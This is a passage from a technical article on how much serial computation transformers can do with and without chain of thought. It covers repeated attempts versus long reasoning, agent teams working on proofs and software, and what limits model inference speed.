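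*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes another unconditional limit, which Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu found in 2024. A transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in a row, each to the result of the one before, if H × d × p is at most n^(1/16^L). Here H is the number of attention operations in each layer, d is how many numbers each of them handles, p is the number of bits in each number, and n is the number of tokens in the input. Even for a tiny model in which H × d × p is 1,000, the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 10⁴⁸ tokens with one layer and 10⁷⁶⁸ with two, so it rules out nothing for texts of realistic length.

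### What written steps add

A transformer can follow the cups by writing their order after every swap, since each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves more generally that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of any Turing machine. Each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it has just written and the direction its head moved. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is now under the head. Attention can add up all the moves so far to find the head's position, then retrieve the symbol written the last time the head was there.

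The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it generates. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer generating about log n tokens remains within TC⁰. A number of tokens proportional to n is enough for the cups, or for any other process with a fixed number of possible states. If the number may grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. They cannot solve more, because an ordinary computer can simulate polynomially many passes in polynomial time.

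Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can evaluate a circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. In their tests on rearranging objects, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, small transformers needed only a few layers with a chain of thought, but without one they needed many layers or failed altogether. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* describes a simpler task, following a series of links, which a one-layer transformer can do by writing down one link at a time.

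*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that even a slightly longer chain of thought lets transformers solve more problems. For example, on inputs of length n, some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 written tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The proof starts by showing that a Turing machine can imitate t written tokens in about t³ steps. If t tokens were enough to solve everything that t⁹ tokens can, then Turing machines could solve in t³ steps everything they can solve in t⁹, which a theorem from 1965 rules out. Padding the input with extra symbols then narrows the gap from t⁹ to any power of t above 1. But a longer chain means more total computation as well as more sequential steps, so the theorem does not show that the extra computation has to be done in sequence.

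*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds are known on the number of tokens a model needs for particular tasks. Most apply to a simplified transformer in which each attention operation picks out a single position. To multiply two numbers, find a median or tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, this transformer needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. To decide whether one point in a network without cycles can be reached from another, it needs at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. For 1,000 points and 5,000 links, that is about 50,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. These bounds depend on the kind of attention. A transformer whose attention can average over many positions with enough precision can count the 1s in a single pass.

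### Blank tokens

Adding blank tokens to a transformer's input also gives it more computation. Each blank has its own list of numbers in every layer, and the model can process all the blanks in one pass because they are known in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the input has n tokens, nᵏ blanks provide one for every way of choosing k places in it. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the model can use a million blanks to examine every pair of tokens at the same time.

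The proof uses an idealised kind of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found much the same result for other kinds, as long as the model has enough memory at each position to tell the positions apart. Blanks make the calculation wider but not deeper, so they probably cannot replace a chain of thought on the cup problem.

"Probably" is necessary because most statements about what transformers cannot do depend on conjectures:

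| Statement | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| A single pass solves only problems in TC⁰, with or without blanks | Proved |
| A single pass cannot follow five cups through every sequence | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A single pass cannot solve every case of Horn satisfiability | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Polynomially many written tokens solve exactly the problems in P | Proved |
| Written tokens can solve problems that blanks cannot | TC⁰ ≠ P |
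| Slightly longer chains of thought can solve more problems | Proved |

If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, a single pass with enough blank tokens could do anything a polynomial-length chain of thought can.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) draws on results like these to propose that AI progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

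They define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the class of problems solvable by circuits with majority gates, polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. TC equals NC, so this matches the definition used here, and it assumes that NC differs from P. Li and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any problem outside TC⁰. The cup problem is probably inherently serial in their sense but not in the sense used here. The difference matters in practice because adding layers in proportion to log n would be enough for the cups, while a P-complete problem would need far more.

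The hypothesis names four kinds of problem as inherently serial:

- **Cellular automata.** The argument rests on the P-completeness of rules such as Rule 110.
- **The mechanics of many bodies.** Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and one another can imitate any computer. An efficient parallel method for predicting all such systems would therefore work for any program.
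- **Sequences of decisions.** Liu and colleagues construct decision problems in which even choosing an approximately optimal action is inherently serial.
- **Mathematical questions.** A school word problem can be drawn as a network in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, much like a circuit.

The second example also applies to predicting video. If a ball rolls behind a wall, a model that has not kept track of it has to work through every collision since the ball was last visible.

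The argument is weakest for mathematical questions. School word problems usually take fewer than ten steps, so they need little depth. Even a long calculation of additions and multiplications parallelises well, by the 1983 theorem on algebraic circuits, unless repeated multiplication gives the resulting polynomial a very high degree. Harder mathematics may well need long chains, but the comparison with circuits does not prove that it does.

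Liu and colleagues state several limits to their hypothesis. Like P-completeness, it concerns only the worst case, and an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough. For problems outside P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of work rather than the need to do it in sequence.

### Why more diffusion steps add no depth

A *diffusion model*, the usual kind of AI system for generating images, starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. Each step runs the same network on the result of the step before. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network is in TC⁰, so is any problem the model can solve with high probability, even with infinitely many steps.

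The proof uses an earlier result about how quickly diffusion converges. After T steps, the distribution of the model's answers differs from the correct one by an amount proportional to d/T, where d is roughly the number of independent quantities in the answer. Ignoring constant factors, 100d steps are therefore enough to get within 1%, no matter how long the question is. If the size of the answer is fixed, so is this number of steps, and a fixed number of passes through a TC⁰ network is still in TC⁰. In practice, too, extra steps soon stop helping much. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which image quality levelled off at about 300 steps and a diffusion language model performed about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

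The theorem does not apply if the answer gets longer as the question does, or if the network is poorly trained or trained for a different objective. The first exception matters for diffusion models that write long texts, because a draft can hold intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the number of steps also grows with the input, successive drafts can serve as a chain of thought.

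### From theorems to trained models

All these limits concern inputs that grow without end, but real models have a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. A reader of Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) asked why theorists assume constant depth when each new model has more layers than the last. Lance Fortnow replied that such theory is hard to match to real systems, and that even a "shallow" network now has hundreds of layers. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes only 20 rounds, so the theorems do not rule out a 100-layer model doing this in one pass.

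He and colleagues measured how far trained transformers get. In their main test, each move is chosen at random from the 60 rearrangements of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce. Random sequences are no easier than the worst case, because one can disguise any sequence as a random one by inserting a random move after each step and undoing it before the next. If TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a single pass can therefore do hardly better than guessing on long enough sequences.

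Small transformers trained to write the arrangement after each move solved every length tested, up to 128 moves. When meaningless tokens replaced this chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 arrangements would give. Models trained without a chain, but shown the correct arrangement at every position during training, could follow about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Each doubling of the layers multiplied the number of moves they could follow by almost four. If that continued, which nobody has tested, 64 layers would be enough for more than 5,000 moves.

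Large language models do much worse than this. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the same problem, described in words as a series of rotations of an object with 60 orientations. Without a chain of thought, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. The largest has 64 layers, so lack of depth cannot explain its failure on a task that a specially trained two-layer network can do. The models did just as badly on two other tasks with 60 states that constant-depth circuits can solve. These results therefore reflect what the models had learned more than the limits of a single pass. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight.

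On mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought just before the answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models still got 13% to 33% right. The drop measures how much these models rely on their chains, but nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on such problems. Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by less than five points, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The order of the sentences hardly matters by then because the model only has to find the one that states the answer.

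### Serial steps without written tokens

A model can also add depth without writing anything. A *looped* transformer sends its lists of numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough blanks, about (log n)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, those that circuits with majority gates can solve with depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. About log n loops are therefore enough for the five-cups problem. If the number of loops may grow as any power of log n, the model can solve everything in NC. A P-complete problem would need more loops than that unless P equals NC.

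Loops can do more than the same number of written tokens. Each loop updates every position at once, so it can combine all neighbouring pairs of swaps, while each written token adds only one new result. A loop also passes on whole lists of numbers, whereas a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports earlier proofs that looped transformers can do any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. When both have about log n iterations, looped transformers can do strictly more than a chain of thought.

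The two methods can also work together. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how a model could, for example, do many steps inside its loops and write down only every tenth one. A reader would then see only a tenth of the steps, and the number of written tokens would no longer measure how much serial computation the model had done.

Such compression has a limit. The theorems of He and colleagues imply that if a task is too deep for a single pass, no training method can reduce its chain to a fixed number of tokens or hidden steps that works for inputs of every length. Hidden steps may also be hard to learn, because ordinary training corrects the tokens a model writes but does not directly guide the computation between them. He and colleagues found signs of this difficulty when they trained small transformers to write down the arrangement only after every second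 move, or less often, and none did better than guessing. Lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, since four-layer models with guidance at every position had followed about 30 moves in a single pass.

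## One long line of reasoning or many attempts

Extra computing power can be used on a question either for one longer chain of thought or for several shorter attempts that run at the same time. Ten attempts of 1,000 tokens take about as much work as one chain of 10,000, and they finish in a tenth of the time. Whether they are as likely to produce the right answer depends on the problem, and on whether anyone can tell which of the ten answers is right.

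### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

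Suppose a chain of 10,000 tokens solves a problem 30% of the time. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens match it if each succeeds only 3.5% of the time, because 1 − 0.965^10 is 30%. The long chain is therefore the better use of 10,000 tokens only if it is more than eight times as likely to succeed as a short one. If short chains succeed 20% of the time, ten of them reach 89%, so the long chain can do only slightly better. If they succeed one time in a million, the long chain is far more likely to solve the problem than ten short ones.

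In practice, attempts by the same model are not independent. A model that solves half of a set of problems 60% of the time and the other half never has an average success rate of 30%. Eight attempts at each problem would solve only about half the set, compared with 94% if every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success.

### Recognising the right answer

Extra attempts are useful only if somebody can pick out a correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the final success rate as the probability that at least one attempt is correct multiplied by the probability that the selection method then chooses a correct one. If each attempt is right 10% of the time, 20 attempts include a right answer 88% of the time, but someone who picks one of the 20 at random is still right only 10% of the time.

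Some answers are easy to check. Anyone can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them, and the proof checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. With a perfect checker the second probability is 1, so the formula gives the final success rate. Programmers often have only a few test cases, which are a partial checker because a program can pass them and still fail on others. In *best-of-n*, a checker scores n answers and the one with the highest score is chosen.

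*Majority voting* needs no checker, because it takes the most common answer. The right answer can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of attempts find it and the rest scatter over many different mistakes, a vote over many attempts will almost always choose it. But if another 40% all make the same mistake, adding attempts makes that mistake more certain to win. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. Two essays or proofs hardly ever do.

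When a question has only two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability 1/2 + ε, a reliable majority vote takes roughly 1/ε² attempts. That is about a hundred attempts if each is right 60% of the time, and about ten thousand if each is right 51% of the time.

### Mazes that defeat short attempts

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed mazes in which short attempts nearly always fail. The model receives a shuffled list of links that form two separate, identical mazes, and has to say which of two exits it can reach from a given starting point. Each maze is a row of junctions. Two corridors, one of three links and one of five, lead from each junction to the next, and a third path leads to a dead end. Nothing near the junction shows which path is which.

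To reach the exit by the shortest route, a walker who chooses at random has to pick the short corridor every time. At the first junction this is one choice in three. At later junctions it is one in four, because the unused corridor from the previous junction ends there too. With d junctions, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

For five junctions, the chance p that a short attempt succeeds is 1/768, so about 2,300 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. For ten junctions, about 2.4 million are needed. A single longer chain can back up after a wrong turn and try another way. A complete search of the five-junction maze lists about 50 points, roughly three times as many as the shortest route. Each further junction adds about ten points to the search but multiplies the number of short attempts needed by four.

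Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on chains of thought of different lengths. On five-junction mazes, a model trained to write the shortest route never produced a valid one. A model trained to write whatever route a search had found succeeded 11% of the time, and one trained to write out the whole search, including wrong turns, always succeeded. When the researchers sampled many short chains and checked each one, the success rate rose roughly as the formula predicts. They also cut the searching model's chains short and used the saved tokens for more attempts, but fewer, longer chains did better at every total number of tokens.

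Three open language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a two-junction maze. They needed about a thousand tokens to do much better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their plan. Below that length, even voting over many attempts helped little.

An attempt can also be too short for any number of repetitions to help. Suppose the two mazes are separate corridors of 100 links, and an algorithm can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that with 49 look-ups or fewer the algorithm is right exactly half the time, so even a vote among a million attempts is no better than a coin toss. With 99 look-ups it is always right. They give only indirect reasons for treating a transformer's chain of thought as a series of look-ups. However, they also proved a theorem about transformers themselves: a vote among polynomially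 many chains of fixed length stays within TC⁰, because majority gates can count the votes. The vote therefore fails on large mazes if, as theorists believe, TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory.

The parallel algorithm for graph connectivity can also solve the maze, by joining short routes into longer ones, so the maze isn't inherently serial. Independent attempts can't join their routes because they don't have access to each other's results. One long chain therefore has an exponential advantage over many *separate* short ones, but processors that share their results can avoid this gap.

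### When a second look adds little

On competition mathematics and programming, many separate attempts have often done better than one long line of reasoning. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with solutions written one after another, where the model was given its earlier answers before each new attempt. The test used 30 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 167 programming problems. For the same number of solutions, the independent ones did better across models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google.

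Gu and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Independent attempts benefit from a vote or a checker, but applying the same selection to the sequence of answers did not close the gap. The longer input did not explain it either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 63%. The most likely cause was that later solutions stayed too close to earlier ones. On one problem whose correct answer is 735, a model gave 147 in its seventh solution and then repeated almost the same argument, with the same answer, in its eighth.

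The models also wrote less when they were given an earlier answer. When they were given the whole history, their chains of thought eventually shrank to an average of fewer than 2,000 tokens. The comparison therefore matched the number of solutions but not the amount of computation, and some of the advantage of independent attempts may come from the extra tokens. Revising a finished answer also differs from continuing an unfinished calculation. Each step of the maze search adds a fact that later steps can use, but a model that rereads its own wrong answer may gain no new information.

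Longer chains can also be less accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains that a model wrote for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was on average between 2.2 and 15.7 percentage points more accurate than one chosen at random. The longest was between 5.4 and 18.8 points less accurate than a random one, though it used up to 75% more tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted the chains of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into five groups by length. On several problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell.

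These results don't prove that the extra length caused the errors. The length of each chain was not fixed in advance, so a chain may be long because the reasoning had already gone wrong, in which case stopping it sooner would not have corrected it. Even so, someone who starts several chains at once could accept the first to finish, which would save time and, on these benchmarks, probably improve accuracy.

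### Counting the cost of every attempt

Yang and colleagues counted the tokens used to choose an answer as well as those used to write it. They gave five cheap models 350 tasks and compared a single answer with two methods that used up to four times as many tokens. The model either wrote three answers and chose the one it judged best, or criticised its answer and revised it if necessary. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of two models whose input limit was large enough for the revision method.

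| Tasks | Flash, one answer | Flash, best of several | Flash, revised | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 76.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Programming (100) | 99.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Work in apps (160) | 48.7% | 50.6% | 34.4% | 92.5% |
| Command line (30) | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 43.3% |

In mathematics, three attempts solved six more problems than one attempt, but they cost 17.6 cents a problem. Opus 5.5 solved more with a single answer, for 10.3 cents a problem. Many attempts are of little use where mistakes are hard to undo, and an agent that has changed files or sent a message can't simply discard that attempt and start again. In the last two rows, Flash therefore compared four plans instead of three answers and carried out only one.

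In programming, accuracy depended heavily on how the submitted program was chosen. Averaged over the five models, using a judge to choose among three programs lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The judge often failed to return a usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing the program that passed the most published examples worked better still. It gave 453 correct submissions out of 500 from the same sets of programs, against 376 for the judge without the fallback, and it cost less. The mathematics problems had no such tests. Voting got 182 of 292 right, and the judge with the same fallback got 186.

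Yang and colleagues also give a simple condition for when revision helps. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)r − pd

If revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, it raises accuracy only while fewer than 80% of first answers are right. The more accurate the first answers are, the less often revision can spoil right ones and still help.

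*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two methods at equal computation. It used two same-sized versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, one trained to write a long chain of thought and the other to answer without one. On short programming exercises, eight attempts without reasoning came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of one attempt with it, and used less than half the time and energy. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate for similar time and energy. Neither method was consistently better across the benchmarks. Programming favours repeated attempts, because the published test cases help to choose among them.

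### Teams that divide a task

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents in a team can exchange results, which independent attempts can't. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this helps, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

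They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the members worked separately and a program joined their results. The other three used a coordinator to assign the work, discussion among the members, or both. Teams had at most four members. Each team shared a budget of reasoning rounds equal to the single agent's, so every member had fewer rounds than the single agent.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
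|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

On financial analysis, the best kind of team had a success rate 81% higher than the single agent's. On the Minecraft tasks, teams lowered the success rate by 39% to 70%. The researchers read the records of the runs to find out why. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone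 could already see, and a third to the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary.

This pattern fits the distinction between work that people can divide and work they must do in sequence, but Kim and colleagues identified it after seeing the results. They had also scored each benchmark from 0 to 1 for difficulty and dependence between steps. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42, so the score did not predict that teams would greatly improve performance on one and harm performance on the other. A statistical model based on several other measurements correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, though these came from the same six benchmarks.

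A team of agents gains nothing when each step depends on the one before, and it does worse than a single agent because it divides a fixed budget among its members. Members repeat one another's work and use tokens on messages, and each may run out of rounds before it reaches the end of the chain. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team needs between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, teams may therefore become less useful for a given task but able to do harder ones.

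Larger gains from teams of agents often come with greater use of computation. In 2025, Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent assigns questions to several helpers, outperformed a single agent by more than 90% in the company's own tests. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, the tool used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed most of the improvement to the extra computation. The company also considered the design less suitable for work whose steps all depend on one another, as they often do in programming.

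Large programs nevertheless have many parts that different agents can write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total rose.

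### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

Some of the largest teams have worked on mathematics, where Lean can check the result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search by about 10,000 agents, which found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. Writing it in Lean took another 17 hours.

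The search combined separate attempts with shared results. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the breakdown can happen and others to prove that it can't, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

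The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

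Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of one agent's time. But the steps that had to be done in sequence took less than four days, starting from what the model had already learned and what others had published. Before the proof appeared, nobody could have ruled out that the problem needed years of reasoning in sequence, even at the speed of an AI system.

It is less clear what the 10,000 agents contributed. They may have divided the proof into parts, or running so many may only have raised the chance that one of them would find a rare good idea. The deciding factor could also have been OpenAI's switch to a better version of its model during the search, or its staff's choice of which problem should get more agents.

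### Dividing a proof whose plan is known

The division of labour is clearer in a project that wrote a known proof in Lean. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete formal version in 11 days in August 2026. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and used about six billion tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need nearly two years to write that many.

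In a proof, later theorems rely on earlier ones, but mathematicians don't have to prove them in that order. Once they agree on the exact statement of a theorem, one can prove it while another uses it to prove the next. If the statement turns out to be wrong, they may have to redo everything that relies on it. According to Anthropic's timeline of the project, the Claude agents wrote the statements, checked one another's and proved them in parallel.

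Using many agents was not enough to achieve this. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. It showed the agents which theorems still needed proving and let them search for results they could reuse. This shared record contained much of what an agent would otherwise have had to remember or ask other agents about.

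The agents also had a plan to follow, a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had already published. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result shows that agents can divide the work of filling in and checking a long argument, but not that they could have divided the work of finding it, which included the year Wiles spent repairing a gap in the first version.

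The company Axiom Math has formalised a whole reference work in a similar way. Its agents translated the Stacks Project, about 7,654 pages of algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. A member of Axiom's staff, quoted by Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, said that the company imposed only a loose hierarchy and that the agents themselves found tasks they could do in parallel.

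More agents can make such work faster, though probably not in proportion. A team of 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 later formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). That is nearly nine times as fast as the first run, with 10 to 40 times as many agents if the first run's "dozens" means 25 to 100. But the second team also used a different model, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of team size.

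### The missing comparison

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported how a single agent would do with the same model and the same number of tokens. By the asymmetry argument, an agent 10,000 times as fast could find the Navier–Stokes proof at least as quickly as the team did. It might also need far fewer tokens, since it would not have to send 2.7 million messages or repeat what others had done. But it might keep returning to one mistaken approach, as the models did in the tests by Gu and colleagues.

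At the speed of the agents OpenAI used, a single agent would need a century to write as many tokens as the team did, so nobody can run the full comparison. A smaller comparison is possible, because the problem about fluids without viscosity took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or around seven months of work for one agent. Researchers could also give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same total number of tokens on a set of problems of that size, and measure how many each team solves.

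## How fast AI systems run and what extra speed costs

How long an agent takes to finish a long chain of reasoning depends largely on how quickly it writes tokens. Leading models write about 50 tokens a second at standard speed. Because transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, some people conclude that AI systems already think millions of times faster than a brain.

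### Clock ticks and neurons

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses Nvidia's A100 graphics chip as an example. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but nothing useful finishes within one tick. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers does about 200 of these in a row for each token. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, or 28 million ticks, so the model writes 50 tokens a second.

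The limit noted earlier, of about a hundred neuron firings in sequence for a quick judgement, is called the *hundred-step rule*. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed it in 1982, estimating that each step takes a few milliseconds and that recognising a face or a word takes a few hundred. They concluded that theories of the mind should not resemble ordinary computer programs, which take millions of steps one after another. The rule covers only quick judgements, since someone who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for about a million steps.

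If one matrix multiplication counts as one step, a token takes 200 steps. A brain takes four milliseconds per step, so it would need 800 milliseconds for 200 steps, and a model that takes 20 milliseconds per token is 40 times as fast. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how many multiplications match what a neuron does in one step.

The essay concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It puts the brain's capacity at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But this comparison counts total operations and ignores how many must happen one after another. A brain that took four milliseconds for each of the 200 sequential steps in producing a token would write barely one token a second, however many neurons shared the work.

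### Comparing models with people

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on special hardware. A token of English averages about three quarters of a word, so these speeds can be compared with typical human speeds.

| Activity | Words per second | Compared with reading |
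|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 1 | 0.25 |
| Speech | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Silent reading | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 560 | 140 |

Other tasks give very different ratios. A transformer processes all the words of a document together, so in less than a minute it can read a book that would take a person five hours. Commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* give an example at each extreme. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. But in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers matched the best human players only when given far more time than the humans.

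Thinking speed is the hardest to compare between people and models, because people do much of their thinking without words and models often write long chains of thought about things a person understands immediately. At 54 tokens a second, a model takes about three minutes to write a chain of 10,000 tokens. Whether that is fast depends on how long a person would need for the same problem, so the most useful comparison is how long each takes to do a task equally well.

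A model can also finish sooner by writing less. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on the company's test of professional work while writing 22% fewer tokens.

### Where the time goes

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. For a single conversation, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. *How fast can an LLM go* notes that each weight takes part in only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), Nvidia's H100 can do 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 would need about 21 milliseconds per token to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Many large models use only some of their weights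 for each token, which reduces the reading.

The usual remedy is to process a *batch* of conversations together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, works through an example in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. It uses an A100 and 16 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Batch | Reading memory | Arithmetic |
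|---|---|---|
| 1 input | 330 microseconds | 1.6 microseconds |
| 256 inputs | 350 microseconds | 400 microseconds |

The chip reads data and does arithmetic at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines the latency. Processing 256 inputs together instead of 1 raises latency from 330 to 400 microseconds and throughput about 210-fold. Beyond 256 inputs, arithmetic time grows in proportion to the batch, so latency rises and throughput hardly improves. Attention benefits much less from batching because the chip must also read stored information about each conversation's earlier text, which can't be shared between conversations.

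Several chips can share one matrix. In Steinhardt's example, four A100s each hold a quarter of it, which cuts the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about 6. But the layers still have to run in order, and the chips have to exchange their results before the next layer can begin. Splitting the matrix across more chips leaves each with less to read and calculate, until exchanging results takes most of the time.

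### Small batches, memory on the chip and guessing ahead

Small batches alone increase speed only slightly. In the example, a batch of one would save 70 microseconds and waste more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Small batches help more when an operator also spreads the model over many chips, because each chip then has fewer weights to read and less arithmetic to do.

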